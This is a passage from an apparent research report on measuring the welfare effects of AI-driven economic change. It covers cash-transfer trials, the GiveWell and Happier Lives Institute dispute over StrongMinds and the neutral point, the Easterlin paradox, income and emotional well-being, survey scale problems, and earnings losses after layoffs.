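The neighbours' gain came mostly from wages, because recipients spent their money locally and local businesses paid their workers more. Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average. Egger and colleagues suspect that businesses could serve more people without hiring or charging more, because the typical shop or mill was staffed only by its owner and had about two customers an hour. They estimate that each dollar sent raised local output by about $2.50, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out less than $1. One of the researchers,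 Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board.

Gains in reported well-being spread in the same way. Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2018), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers in Kenya*, surveyed the same villages about ten months after the last payment. Subjective well-being was 0.09 SD higher among recipients and 0.11 SD higher among their better-off neighbours, who were ineligible for the money. Envy had been a serious worry, but it does not seem to have outweighed the neighbours' gains.

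Results from other poor and middle-income countries are similar. McGuire and colleagues (2020), in *Cash transfers*, combined 37 studies covering 112,245 people and found an average gain of 0.10 SD in well-being and mental health after two years. They found no significant harm to non-recipients. The effect shrank slowly, by about 0.02 SD a year. Orkin and Ridley, using the final version of that analysis, report that a typical transfer's effect would take ten years to disappear. That is an extrapolation, since few researchers have followed recipients for more than five years.

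### Infant deaths

In 2023 researchers returned to the Siaya villages and recorded 101,405 births. When a child had died, they asked relatives about the illness to establish the likely cause of death. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) used these records in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* to test whether the money had reduced child deaths.

In poor households in the comparison villages, about 40 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday. The transfers prevented 19.5 deaths per 1,000 babies, a fall of 48 percent, or 44 percent with a simpler statistical method. The researchers had named infant and child deaths as their main outcomes before analysing the data. The two groups of villages had similar death rates before the programme.

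Deaths fell by about 40 per 1,000 among babies whose families were receiving money in the month of the birth, but cash that arrived before the pregnancy made no measurable difference. Once the payments ended, death rates in the two groups of villages converged again. The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence for the overall fall in deaths. Walker and colleagues had planned a different method for the timing analysis, but it implied that cash increased deaths at every stage of pregnancy. They judged that method biased, because the overall fall in deaths contradicts it, and replaced it. Their reasoning is sound, but they chose the replacement after seeing that the planned method had failed.

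The money seems to have reduced deaths largely through its effects on mothers. Hospital births rose by 45 percent, and deaths from complications of pregnancy and birth fell more than deaths from any other cause. Women in the last three months of pregnancy or the first three months after birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, a fall of more than half, which an employment measure would count as harm.

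Consumption would also have been a misleading guide for donors. Infant deaths fell mainly in households that a statistical model predicted would gain least in later spending, apparently because these families used the money for rest and care instead of earning more. A charity that picked recipients by their expected gain in consumption would have passed over many of the families whose babies the cash was most likely to save. This pattern comes from a smaller sample, and Walker and colleagues had not planned to test for it, so it needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

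The effect on deaths would hardly have shown up in average life satisfaction either. If half of the 6,347 births to poor households in 2015–17 were in villages that received cash, the programme saved roughly 60 babies among more than 10,500 households, too few to shift the average noticeably.

### Why the American results were flatter

American recipients reported better well-being only in the first year, and their health did not improve. The difference in poverty is the obvious explanation, and a good one for infant deaths. Edward Miguel, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on the infant mortality study, told Michigan Public's *Researchers discover a secret weapon that saves babies' lives* (2025) that infant and child mortality is about ten times as high in rural Kenya as in the United States. At a tenth of the Kenyan rate, about four deaths would be expected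 among the 1,000 births in the Baby's First Years trial, too few to distinguish even a halving from chance.

Poverty explains less of the gap in reported well-being. Orkin and Ridley report that doubling a household's income through cash raises well-being by about 0.2 SD in the first year. After accounting for their lower earnings, the OpenResearch households had about $8,200 more a year on an average income of $29,900, which is 0.35 of a doubling on a log scale. Evidence from Kenya and similar settings suggests that this should have raised well-being by at most 0.07 SD, close to the smallest effect that a trial of 3,000 people can detect on a single question. The flat American averages are therefore compatible with a small gain in line with the evidence from poor countries, but hard to reconcile with a large one. The size of the payments cannot explain why the early gains vanished.

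Other differences may explain that. American recipients and their partners worked less. Orkin and Ridley, by contrast, cite a re-analysis of seven cash programmes in six poorer countries, covering 46,000 adults, in which eligibility for cash changed neither employment nor hours. The Kenyan programme also paid roughly a third of the households in the villages it covered, so recipients gained from their neighbours' spending as well as their own payment, whereas OpenResearch paid scattered individuals.

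Part of the gain from cash in poorer countries may come from people feeling lucky to have been chosen, since even very small transfers seem to bring some improvement in McGuire and colleagues' data. If so, a programme that paid everyone might produce less happiness per dollar than the trials suggest.

### The dispute over StrongMinds

The charity StrongMinds treats women with depression in Uganda and Zambia in groups of five to ten. Each group meets a trained facilitator, who need not be a professional therapist, for 90 minutes once or twice a week over four to eight weeks. In 2021 the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that ranks charities by the WELLBYs they produce, estimated that StrongMinds was 12 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, with a plausible range from 4 to 24.

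GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors and counts the Against Malaria Foundation among its top choices, published a reply in March 2023 that kept the institute's method but changed most of the inputs. Both groups multiply the effect on the woman by the effect on her household, convert the result from standard deviations of depression into points of life satisfaction, and divide by the cost.

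| Step | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effect on depression | 0.8 SD | 0.8 SD |
| Extra discounts for bias and weaker delivery at scale | None | × 0.51 |
| Multiplier for how long the effect lasts | × 2.1 | × 1.7 |
| Multiplier for the rest of the household | × 3.6 | × 1.6 |
| Life-satisfaction points per SD | × 2.17 | × 1.56 |
| WELLBYs per woman treated | 13.2 | 1.8 |
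| Cost per woman treated | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute both put cash at about 8 WELLBYs per $1,000, but GiveWell relied largely on the institute's analysis of cash, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. GiveWell called its adjustments subjective and gave a range of 3 to 57 WELLBYs per $1,000 for StrongMinds.

Most of the gap between 77 and 17 comes from the gains to the woman and her household. GiveWell took 20 percent off for social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that please the person asking. A woman who is grateful for the sessions may report fewer symptoms than she has. But there is little evidence that this bias is large. Orkin and Ridley describe an experiment in which researchers told some respondents that they expected higher depression scores and others that they expected lower ones, and the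 answers did not differ. In trials of mental health treatment, clinicians' diagnoses and patients' own reports also give nearly identical results. Suicide statistics, which do not depend on what people tell interviewers, suggest that the benefit of cash is real. Suicides fell by 18 percent where Indonesia introduced a cash programme.

GiveWell took off another 15 percent because journals favour positive results, and 25 percent because charities rarely deliver a programme at scale as well as researchers do in a trial. The 25 percent discount is hard to judge because data are missing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *strongminds should not be a top rated charity yet*, objects that StrongMinds had promised in 2017 to keep following up its patients after 6 or 12 months but had published those results only for its first two groups.

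Household effects were even harder to estimate. The institute assumed that a woman lived with about five other people and that each of them gained 53 percent as much as she did. The percentage came from three small studies of families whose children had a severe neurological illness, had been in car accidents, or had psychiatric disorders. Helping a mother who spends most of her time caring for a sick child may well help the child more than therapy would help a typical family. The institute cut its figure to 38 percent after a critic pointed out that the parents' depression had got worse in the car-accident study. GiveWell guessed that the figure was 15 percent.

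The two groups also disagreed about how fast the benefit fades. GiveWell doubted that a few weeks of group therapy could help much beyond a year, since nobody had shown lasting effects for this type.

The conversion from depression to life satisfaction mattered less, but it can overstate the benefit. Life satisfaction varies less among depressed people than in a whole population, so one SD of improvement among them is worth fewer points. GiveWell cut the figure by 20 percent for this reason and by another 10 percent because relief from depression may not translate fully into life satisfaction.

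The Happier Lives Institute defended itself in *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023). By then it estimated a benefit of 10.5 WELLBYs per woman, and GiveWell's estimate of 1.8 was 83 percent lower. The institute accepted only 5 percent of that reduction as clearly supported and thought another 45 percent was plausible but of uncertain size. About 35 percent came from GiveWell's reading of the evidence on households, which the institute disputed. It rejected the remaining 15 percent or so, which GiveWell had cut for fading effects.

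The Happier Lives Institute's later estimates were much closer to GiveWell's. Its next full analysis put the household effect at 16 percent, almost exactly GiveWell's guess, and took 36 percent off for publication bias. In November 2024 the institute estimated that therapy produced 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, or 5.3 times as much as cash. It based that figure on 1.80 WELLBYs for each woman treated, including the benefit to her family, and a cost of $45. GiveWell had reached the same 1.8 in 2023 and got 17 per $1,000 only because it assumed a cost of $105. At $45, its figure would also have been 40.

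The Happier Lives Institute's 2026 website still lists StrongMinds as a top charity, at $25 per WELLBY. The institute has paused its recommendation of Friendship Bench, a Zimbabwean therapy charity that had scored slightly better, while it reassesses the evidence. GiveWell's 2023 assessment rated StrongMinds about a quarter as cost-effective as GiveWell's best options, mainly malaria nets, and below them even in the optimistic case. But GiveWell's best guess was also that therapy was 2.3 times as cost-effective as cash. By 2024, neither organisation's central estimate in WELLBYs favoured cash over StrongMinds, and their remaining disagreement was over how therapy compares with saving lives.

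### How cash and therapy swap places

Only a few researchers have tested cash and therapy in the same population. In *The Comparative Impact of Cash Transfers and a Psychotherapy Program*, Haushofer, Mudida and Shapiro randomly offered 5,756 people in rural Kenya cash, a five-week course of psychotherapy, both or neither. The cash transfer was $485, about 20 months of one person's consumption according to the World Bank's *Maybe money can buy happiness*. A year later, people who received cash consumed more, owned more and felt better. Therapy had no measurable effect on money or mood, even among people who started with poor mental health, and people who received both did about as well as those who received only cash.

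The trial gives reason to doubt that therapy works wherever it is offered, but it provides little direct evidence about StrongMinds. It tested a different programme and offered it to a general low-income population instead of selecting people with depression. Orkin and Ridley call the result unusual, since this kind of therapy typically reduces depression strongly. They conclude that existing evidence is not enough to tell whether cash or therapy raises well-being more cheaply, partly because most therapy trials enrol people who are already ill and have the most to gain.

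The Kenyan figures can still show how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose a donor has $1,000 and counts doublings of consumption, where one unit means that one person's consumption doubles for one year. A $1,000 transfer equals 75 percent of a recipient household's annual spending, and Walker and colleagues report that recipients spend at least 80 percent of it in the first year or two. If they spend 80 percent within a year, their spending rises by 0.8 × 75 = 60 percent, which is log₂(1.6) = 0.68 of a doubling. The average household has 4.3 members, so the transfer buys 0.68 × 4.3 = 2.9 units. The best available estimate of therapy's effect on consumption is the zero from the Kenyan trial.

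| What $1,000 buys | Cash | StrongMinds therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of one person's consumption for a year | 2.9 | 0 |
| WELLBYs, GiveWell (2023) | 8 | 17 |
| WELLBYs, Happier Lives Institute (2024) | 7.5 | 40 |

A donor who counts consumption should choose cash, one who counts WELLBYs should choose therapy, and neither would be wrong. Cash does better on consumption by construction, because recipients can spend it, and therapy has a similar advantage on a questionnaire about mood.

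The zero for therapy's effect on consumption is the weakest number in the table. It comes from a therapy that did not improve mood either, and a woman who recovers from depression may well earn more. At $105 each, $1,000 treats nine or ten women. If their households average 5.3 people, as GiveWell estimates, a rise of about 4 percent in their households' spending for one year would match the 2.9 units from cash. At $45 each, a rise of less than 2 percent would be enough. A survey could easily miss an effect that small, so the ranking by consumption is less certain than it looks.

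Paid work also raises incomes. Orkin and Ridley describe an experiment among refugees in Bangladesh in which a paid job improved mental health four times as much as the same payment without work. The two groups would have been equal on an income measure. The refugees had few chances to work, so the mental health result may not carry over to people with ordinary jobs, but it supports Marinescu's suspicion that cash cannot replace everything a job provides.

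### Comparing lives saved with lives improved

Malaria nets mostly prevent deaths, which adds years of life rather than raising people's survey answers as therapy does. To count those years in WELLBYs, an analyst has to decide how much a year at a given level of life satisfaction is worth compared with no life. This requires a neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which living is neither better nor worse than not living.

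Comparing cash with therapy doesn't require a neutral point. Raising a woman's life satisfaction from 4 to 5 for a year produces one WELLBY wherever the neutral point lies, because she is alive in both cases. The neutral point does affect the result when a programme changes how long people live.

The Happier Lives Institute's formula, as GiveWell sets it out, multiplies two numbers:

WELLBYs per death prevented = (average life satisfaction − neutral point) × years of life gained

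The institute used an average life satisfaction of 4.95 out of 10. It assumed that preventing one malaria death costs $3,000 and lets someone who would have died at 20 live to 70, a gain of 50 years. With a neutral point of 0.5, each death prevented is worth (4.95 − 0.5) × 50 = 222.5 WELLBYs, or 74 per $1,000. Sparing relatives grief adds 2.4 per $1,000, and higher incomes among people who avoid malaria add another 4, for a total of 81.

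| Neutral point | Malaria nets, WELLBYs per $1,000 | StrongMinds at 40 | Cash at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | Nets win | Nets win |
| 0.5 | 81 | Nets win | Nets win |
| 2 | 56 | Nets win | Nets win |
| 3 | 39 | Therapy wins narrowly | Nets win |
| 4 | 22 | Therapy wins | Nets win |
| 5 | 6 | Therapy wins | Cash wins narrowly |

The nets, the therapy and the people are the same in every row. With the institute's latest figure for StrongMinds, nets and therapy tie at a neutral point of about 2.9. The tie is at 4.3 with GiveWell's estimate of 17, and was at 0.7 with the old estimate of 77. Much of the early argument about StrongMinds was therefore about a range of neutral points that many people would find reasonable. Later revisions have made nets the safer choice for anyone who puts the neutral point low.

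GiveWell uses a neutral point of 0.5. The Happier Lives Institute takes no position, but complains that GiveWell chose the assumptions most favorable to saving lives without telling readers that other reasonable choices reverse the ranking. The complaint is fair, but the institute's short reply leaves out a problem with a high neutral point. If the neutral point is 5, the average person in the formula, at 4.95, has a life slightly worse than none, so preventing that person's death does a little harm, apart from the effects on relatives and incomes. Few donors or governments would accept that conclusion about most of the people they are trying to help.

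GiveWell also tested its own figures against intuition. The institute's 2023 estimates implied that treating about 19 women was worth as much as preventing a young child's death, which GiveWell found hard to believe. GiveWell's own best guess implied 137 women. Intuitions about such trade-offs are unreliable, as GiveWell concedes, but anyone who adopts a neutral point is committed to an exchange rate of this kind and ought to examine it.

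The neutral point is only one of the moral choices in the formula. Another is multiplying by all the remaining years, which assumes deprivationism, the view that death is bad because of the life it takes away. Epicureans hold that death cannot be bad for the person who dies, since that person no longer exists to suffer the loss. On their view, the main term is zero and nets produce only 6.4 WELLBYs per $1,000 through their effects on grief and income, which is less than cash produces.

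Cash also prevented infant deaths in Siaya, but the estimates of about 8 WELLBYs for cash came from surveys of living people and did not include the babies. At a neutral point of 0.5, and with a baby's life valued at the same 222.5 WELLBYs, the 60 or so deaths prevented by more than $10 million in transfers add a little over 1 WELLBY per $1,000. If every payment had reached a family in the month of a birth, when cash prevented about 40 deaths per 1,000 births, the addition would be nearly 9 and the score for cash would double. Even then, preventing a death would cost about $25,000 in transfers, against $3,000 for nets. GiveDirectly expects its cost per life saved to remain higher than that of dedicated health programmes, and has begun a pilot that sends cash to pregnant women in rural Kenya.

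## Economic growth and reported happiness

Cash trials raise the incomes of a few thousand people, but transformative AI could raise incomes severalfold across whole countries. Economists have argued for fifty years about whether people report being happier when their whole country gets richer. If they don't, average life satisfaction would barely change after an enormous gain in living standards, and a government that relied on that measure would conclude that AI had done almost nothing for people.

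### Easterlin's paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans reported being happier than poorer ones at any one time, but that average happiness fluctuated without a lasting rise as the country grew richer. His explanation was that people judge their income against other people's, so a raise makes someone happier if others don't get one, but not if everyone's income rises together. A second explanation is that people get used to higher incomes. This adaptation, known as the "hedonic treadmill", may also have erased the early gains in the OpenResearch trial. Under either explanation, an AI boom that raised all incomes equally would leave average happiness about where it started.

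Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, replied that Easterlin had too few countries and too little data to detect the relationship between income and happiness. Early researchers had also plotted happiness against income in dollars, which makes the curve look flat among rich countries. Plotted against the logarithm of income, it is close to a straight line, with no income level at which satisfaction stops rising. Each doubling of income is associated with the same rise in satisfaction in rich countries as in poor ones.

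Stevenson and Wolfers then worked with Daniel Sacks to test the theory that satisfaction depends partly on a person's own income and partly on how it compares with the national average. Under this theory, the satisfaction gap between rich and poor people in one country reflects both effects, while the gap between rich and poor countries reflects only the first. If comparison matters a lot, satisfaction should therefore rise much more steeply with income within countries than between them. In *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth* (2010), Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers estimated that satisfaction rises by 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations per log unit of income (a 2.7-fold rise) within countries, and by 0.3 to 0.4 between them. They concluded that comparison plays a minor role at best.

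Their evidence on growth itself was weaker. As countries grew, satisfaction rose by 0.51 SD per log unit in the World Values Survey and by 0.17 in Eurobarometer, a survey of European Union members. Four countries with extreme changes (Russia, Hungary, Slovenia and South Korea) supplied much of the variation. Without them, the long-run World Values estimate fell to 0.26 with a standard error of 0.15, which is compatible with both no effect and the full slope seen between countries.

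Easterlin replied that his critics had measured short-term fluctuations, while the paradox concerns trends over decades. Happiness and income rise and fall together in booms and recessions, and a short series mostly captures those movements. Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, estimated trends for 67 countries in the World and European Values Surveys, covering 27 years on average. They excluded 13 formerly communist countries whose happiness data begin only after the economic collapse of the 1990s, so their data show a recovery, not a long-term trend. In the remaining 54 countries, happiness did not rise significantly faster where the economy grew faster. A shorter series from the Gallup World Poll gave the same result for 96 countries.

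Sacks and colleagues had already tested an earlier version of the objection about communist countries and found that satisfaction rose with growth both inside and outside that group. But their first and last observations of a country were only about eleven years apart on average, so Easterlin and O'Connor have better data on the long run.

The logarithmic view predicts that growth should help most in poor countries, but evidence from some of them is a problem for it. O'Connor (2026), in a review also called *The Easterlin Paradox*, notes that Nigeria's GDP per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell. In India satisfaction stagnated through rapid growth, and in Brazil it rose only modestly while GDP more than doubled. Easterlin argued that rich countries are still happier because the countries of north-western Europe, which industrialised first,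 were also the first to build safety nets and protect workers. If the safety nets produced the happiness, AI-driven growth without them may not make people happier.

### What a tenfold rise in income predicts

The two sides report their results in different units, which obscures how far apart they are. Easterlin and O'Connor estimate that if growth were one percentage point a year faster, happiness would take 1,000 years to rise by one point according to the Values Surveys, and 500 years according to Gallup. Their largest estimated effect in any sample is a one-point rise in 100 years. One extra percentage point of growth a year for a century multiplies income by 2.7, or one log unit, so this estimate is a slope of one point per log unit, as steep as any the critics need for their argument. The 500-year and 1,000-year estimates correspond to slopes of 0.2 and 0.1.

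*Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being in 109 nations*, by Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, uses Gallup answers from more than 90,000 people who rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best). Each log unit of income was associated with a rating 0.66 points higher, or 0.34 after adjusting for people's circumstances and features of their country. When the analysis also included each person's rank in the national income distribution, the association with income fell to 0.07 points and was no longer significant, while moving from the bottom rank to the top was associated with an increase of almost one point.

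The predicted gain in reported happiness is the slope times the change in log income, which is ln(3) = 1.10 for a tripling of income and ln(10) = 2.30 for a tenfold rise.

| Estimate | Slope (points per log unit) | Income × 3 | Income × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues, no adjustment | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.53 |
| Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues, adjusted | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
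| Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues, adjusted, with income rank | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, Gallup trends | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, Values Survey trends | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The range from Sacks and colleagues, 0.3 to 0.4 SD per unit of log income, implies a gain of 0.33 to 0.44 SD if income triples and 0.69 to 0.92 SD if it rises tenfold.

The row with income rank gives the least reason to expect AI-driven growth to raise reported happiness, because growth that raises everyone's income equally changes nobody's rank. That may be too pessimistic, since the adjustment for country features includes measures of economic development. If growth pays for better hospitals and roads, the adjustment removes part of growth's effect. When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues left the country features out, absolute income became significant again. The effect of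 rank also disappeared when they divided household income by the number of people living on it. They suggest this is because people compare the incomes they can see.

Even the steepest of these slopes would be hard to detect in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. Their extreme scenario puts GDP 32 percent above its no-AI path in 2030, which implies a gain of 0.66 × ln(1.32), or about 0.18 points. If a survey asks 1,000 people a year and their answers have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two years has a margin of error of about the same size.

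Growth would raise average satisfaction less if the gains went to the rich. Average satisfaction follows the average of people's log incomes, which in that case rises by less than the log of average income. In the invented economy of 100 adults, output per head rose by 30 percent. If that growth had been shared equally, the predicted gain in satisfaction would be 0.17 points. Because ninety people lost a little and ten more than doubled their income, the predicted gain is 0.02 points, which rounds to the "no change" in the table.

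In the adjusted version of the same regressions, unemployed people rated their lives 0.59 points lower than full-time employees with the same income. Ratings rose 0.34 points per log unit of income, so an unemployed person would need almost six times the income to close that gap. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs. Monthly income reported in surveys also includes temporary ups and downs, which flattens the slope. Sacks and colleagues suggest scaling such slopes up by about 80 percent, which would lower the multiple to 2.6.

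### Day-to-day feelings and the $75,000 threshold

All of these figures come from questions that ask people to rate their lives overall. Answers to questions about how people felt during the day may follow income differently. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that questioned 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. Ratings on the ladder rose steadily with log income. A roughly fourfold difference in income went with a difference of 0.64 points on the ladder, or about 0.46 points per log unit, which is in the middle of the range above. Daily emotions also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. Above that, people with higher incomes were no more likely to report happiness, enjoyment or smiling the day before, and no less likely to report worry or sadness.

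Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such threshold. A phone app asked 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, and they gave 1.7 million answers on a sliding scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". The slope above $80,000 was almost identical to the slope below it (0.110 and 0.109). Killingsworth suspected that Kahneman and Deaton's yes-or-no questions had created a ceiling, because someone who already answers yes to "enjoyment" has no way to report a better day. Only 5.5 percent of answers on the sliding scale were at the top. However, the participants were volunteers and were not representative of the country.

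The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found both patterns. Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off, perhaps because money does little to relieve bereavement or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below. Kahneman and Deaton's yes-or-no questions had in effect measured unhappiness, since they did not distinguish contented people from very happy ones.

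The effects are still small. The correlation between happiness and log income was 0.09, and the typical person in a household on $250,000 scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the typical person on $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache. An average of daily feelings would also hide the unequal gains, because the most miserable people gained least from high incomes.

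Whether stress rises or falls with income depends on the survey. Akkiraju and Rao, in *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress*, used answers from 2.05 million American adults and found that stress became less common with income up to about $63,000 and more common above it. Killingsworth's participants, however, reported slightly less stress at higher incomes.

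### What a 7 means

The 0 to 10 scale also has a ceiling, although it is further off. Americans averaged 6.76 on the ladder in Kahneman and Deaton's data. At 0.66 points per log unit of income, a tenfold rise in income would bring the average to about 8.3, and a 130-fold rise would bring it to 10. But someone who already answers 9 can gain at most one point, however much their life improves, so the average would start to flatten long before it reached 10.

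A harder problem is that people may rescale their answers, changing what the numbers stand for. The top of Gallup's ladder is "the best possible life for you". Suppose a person's life is worth 60 in some fixed unit and the best life they can imagine is worth 100, so they answer 6. AI then cures their arthritis and halves their working week, and their life is now worth 90. But they have also seen what else AI can do, and the best life they can imagine is now worth 150. They answer 6 again, though they are much better off. Adaptation would also produce flat answers, but a person who has adapted feels no better than before. Only rescaling is a measurement error, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from the answers alone.

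Comparisons between countries are evidence against the view that people fully adapt to higher incomes or fully redefine their scales. Countries' relative incomes change slowly (the correlation between their log GDP per head in 1980 and in 2006 was 0.93), so people in rich countries have had decades to do either, yet they still report much higher satisfaction. Sacks and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out people everywhere measuring themselves against a world standard. Their estimates of growth over time don't rule it out either. To correct for changes in the questionnaires, they removed any shift common to all countries in a given survey wave, which also removes any worldwide rise in expectations. If AI raised living standards everywhere at once, this correction would remove most of the effect on reported satisfaction.

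Bond and Lang's objection applies even if nobody changes how they use the scale. Survey answers show the order of the steps but not their size, so a move from 9 to 10 need not represent the same gain in happiness as a move from 5 to 6. Suppose everyone in a group of 100 answers 7 before AI, and afterwards 55 people answer 5 and 45 answer 10. The average rises from 7 to 7.25. But if each step above 7 represents only half as much happiness as each step below it, a 10 counts as 8.5 and the average falls to about 6.6, so the same answers lead to the opposite conclusion about AI.

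*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2018) reworked nine well-known findings, including the Easterlin paradox. Its proof that rankings can reverse is about the happiness underlying people's survey answers. Suppose that happiness follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Replacing each person's happiness x with e^x keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The new average is e^(m + s²/2), so a wider spread now raises the average. If one group has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has 0.8 and 1.5, the first is happier on average. After stretching, the averages are about 4.5 and 6.9, so the second is happier. Stretching the top or the bottom of the scale in this way can reverse any ranking of averages unless the two groups have exactly the same spread. AI that widened inequality would probably also widen the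 spread of happiness.

One answer is to compare medians instead of averages, as *Robust ranking of happiness outcomes* does. Stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle, so it doesn't change a ranking by medians. In the example of 100 people, the median answer falls from 7 to 5, which is a decline however the scale is stretched. But choosing the median is also a moral choice, because it gives no weight to how much the 45 winners gained.

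Another answer is to work out how uneven the steps would have to be to reverse the result. In the same example, the average falls if each step above 7 is worth less than about four fifths of a step below it. That is easy to believe, so the rise of 0.25 is not very reliable. If only 20 people had dropped to 5 and the other 80 had gone up to 10, the upper steps would have to be worth less than a sixth of the lower ones. If the share of people at or below each step has not increased anywhere on the scale, relabelling the answers cannot reverse the result.

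Researchers have also checked survey answers about happiness against other evidence. People who report high well-being smile and laugh more, sleep better, and have friends who independently describe them as happy. Stevenson and Wolfers accept that this evidence supports comparisons between people in one population better than comparisons between countries or decades.

The way surveys ask about emotion can change whether happiness appears to rise with GDP. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries published in July 2026, measured emotion with several questions answered on graded scales instead of yes or no. Daily emotions were better in countries with higher GDP and improved within countries as GDP grew. Poor measurement may partly explain the weak results of earlier studies.

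Small changes in a survey can shift reported happiness as much as decades of economic growth. Reordering the questions in the US General Social Survey changed reported happiness substantially. Japan was long a standard example of growth without rising happiness, until Stevenson and Wolfers allowed for changes in its survey and found gains about as large as the logarithmic relation between income and happiness predicts. O'Connor writes that the picture of a ladder in Gallup's question may prompt people to think about wealth and power more than a plain question about satisfaction does, which would make Gallup's results correlate more strongly with GDP.

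### Stevenson on income, meaning and work

Betsey Stevenson has since applied this research to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. She asks whether the income from AGI would make people happier and how they would find meaning without work. On the first question, she accepts the logarithmic relation between income and well-being, so average well-being could rise a lot if the gains are widely shared but would rise only a little otherwise.

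Stevenson also concedes that the United States has grown richer without growing happier. Since the early 1990s the share of Americans who say they are "not too happy" has risen and the share who are "very happy" has fallen. Stevenson attributes this to the gains going mostly to people with high incomes and to Americans becoming lonelier. Time spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, mostly before the pandemic. This puts Stevenson closer to Easterlin's side than the long dispute suggests. O'Connor cites research in which growth goes with rising happiness mainly where inequality is stable or falling and social ties hold up. Both sides could therefore expect happiness to stay flat after an unequal AI boom, but they would disagree about whether the money had helped.

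A sense of meaning in life is much less closely linked to income than life satisfaction is. Fewer people in rich countries than in poor ones find meaning in their lives, but income is probably not the reason. In Gallup's survey of 132 countries, the difference disappears once researchers account for how religious people are. In 2024, Japan's government began asking people to rate their sense of *ikigai*, roughly what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Richer people reported somewhat more of it, but the link to income was much weaker than for life satisfaction. People with high scores also volunteered more and were more involved in their communities.

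Stevenson expects a long delay between new technology and better lives, based on two episodes. The first is the "Engels pause" in Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per head rose but real wages barely did. Someone born when the new machines arrived could finish their working life before people like them saw any benefit. Industrialisation would have been judged much more harshly in 1830 than in 1900, so the date of measurement can matter as much as the measure.

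The second example is housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the toil, but standards of cleanliness rose with them, and in 1965 American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers together do now. Many housewives came to feel that the work no longer had a purpose. Many turned to education and paid work, and women's participation in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century. Stevenson expects AI to raise standards in offices in the same way before it frees anyone's time. The parallel is weaker after that, because housewives could move into paid jobs, while office workers displaced by AGI might have no equivalent to move to. To address this, Stevenson proposes that societies give more recognition to roles outside the market, such as carer, neighbour, mentor and volunteer.

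In the published comment on the chapter, Marinescu is less sure that income and happiness will stay linked. American women's life satisfaction fell over decades when their economic position improved, both among mothers who stayed at home and among those with jobs. Marinescu suspects the cause was a change in social norms that required women to succeed at both work and family. If norms can break the link, the relationship estimated from past data may not hold in a world with little work, and the gains predicted from a tripling of income would be unreliable even with perfect surveys.

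Marinescu also discusses the philosopher John Danaher's worries that when machines do the work, people lose the sense that their actions make a difference in the world and the chance to contribute something of value to others. Marinescu thinks neither requires a particular kind of job, and gives the example of Hirayama, the toilet cleaner in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, whose life has meaning because of the care he takes and the help he gives to strangers. But while wages give people a reason to turn up to work, Marinescu points out that no similar mechanism encourages them to pursue whatever makes their lives worth living.

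## Layoffs, import competition and death rates

Death records avoid the main weakness of happiness surveys, which is that people may change how they use the rating scale. Economists have used these records to study mass layoffs, import competition, industrial robots and recessions, and the results seem to conflict. Death rates rose among men who lost steady jobs and in areas that lost factories, but fell in the places hit hardest by the recession of 2007–09. A government would need to know why these results differ before judging an economic change by mortality.

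### Earnings and deaths after a mass layoff

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) is the standard study of what a layoff costs workers. It used state payroll records to follow workers in Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986. The working-paper version compares 9,568 people who left their employer between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. All of them had been with their firm since at least 1974. To separate layoffs from resignations and sackings, the study focused on people who left firms that had shrunk by more than 30 percent.

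Six years later these workers still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss of 25 percent of their old pay. The gap barely narrowed after the third year. Factory workers and workers from other businesses lost about the same share of their pay. The researchers estimate that a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's would have reduced the long-term loss by only 30 percent.

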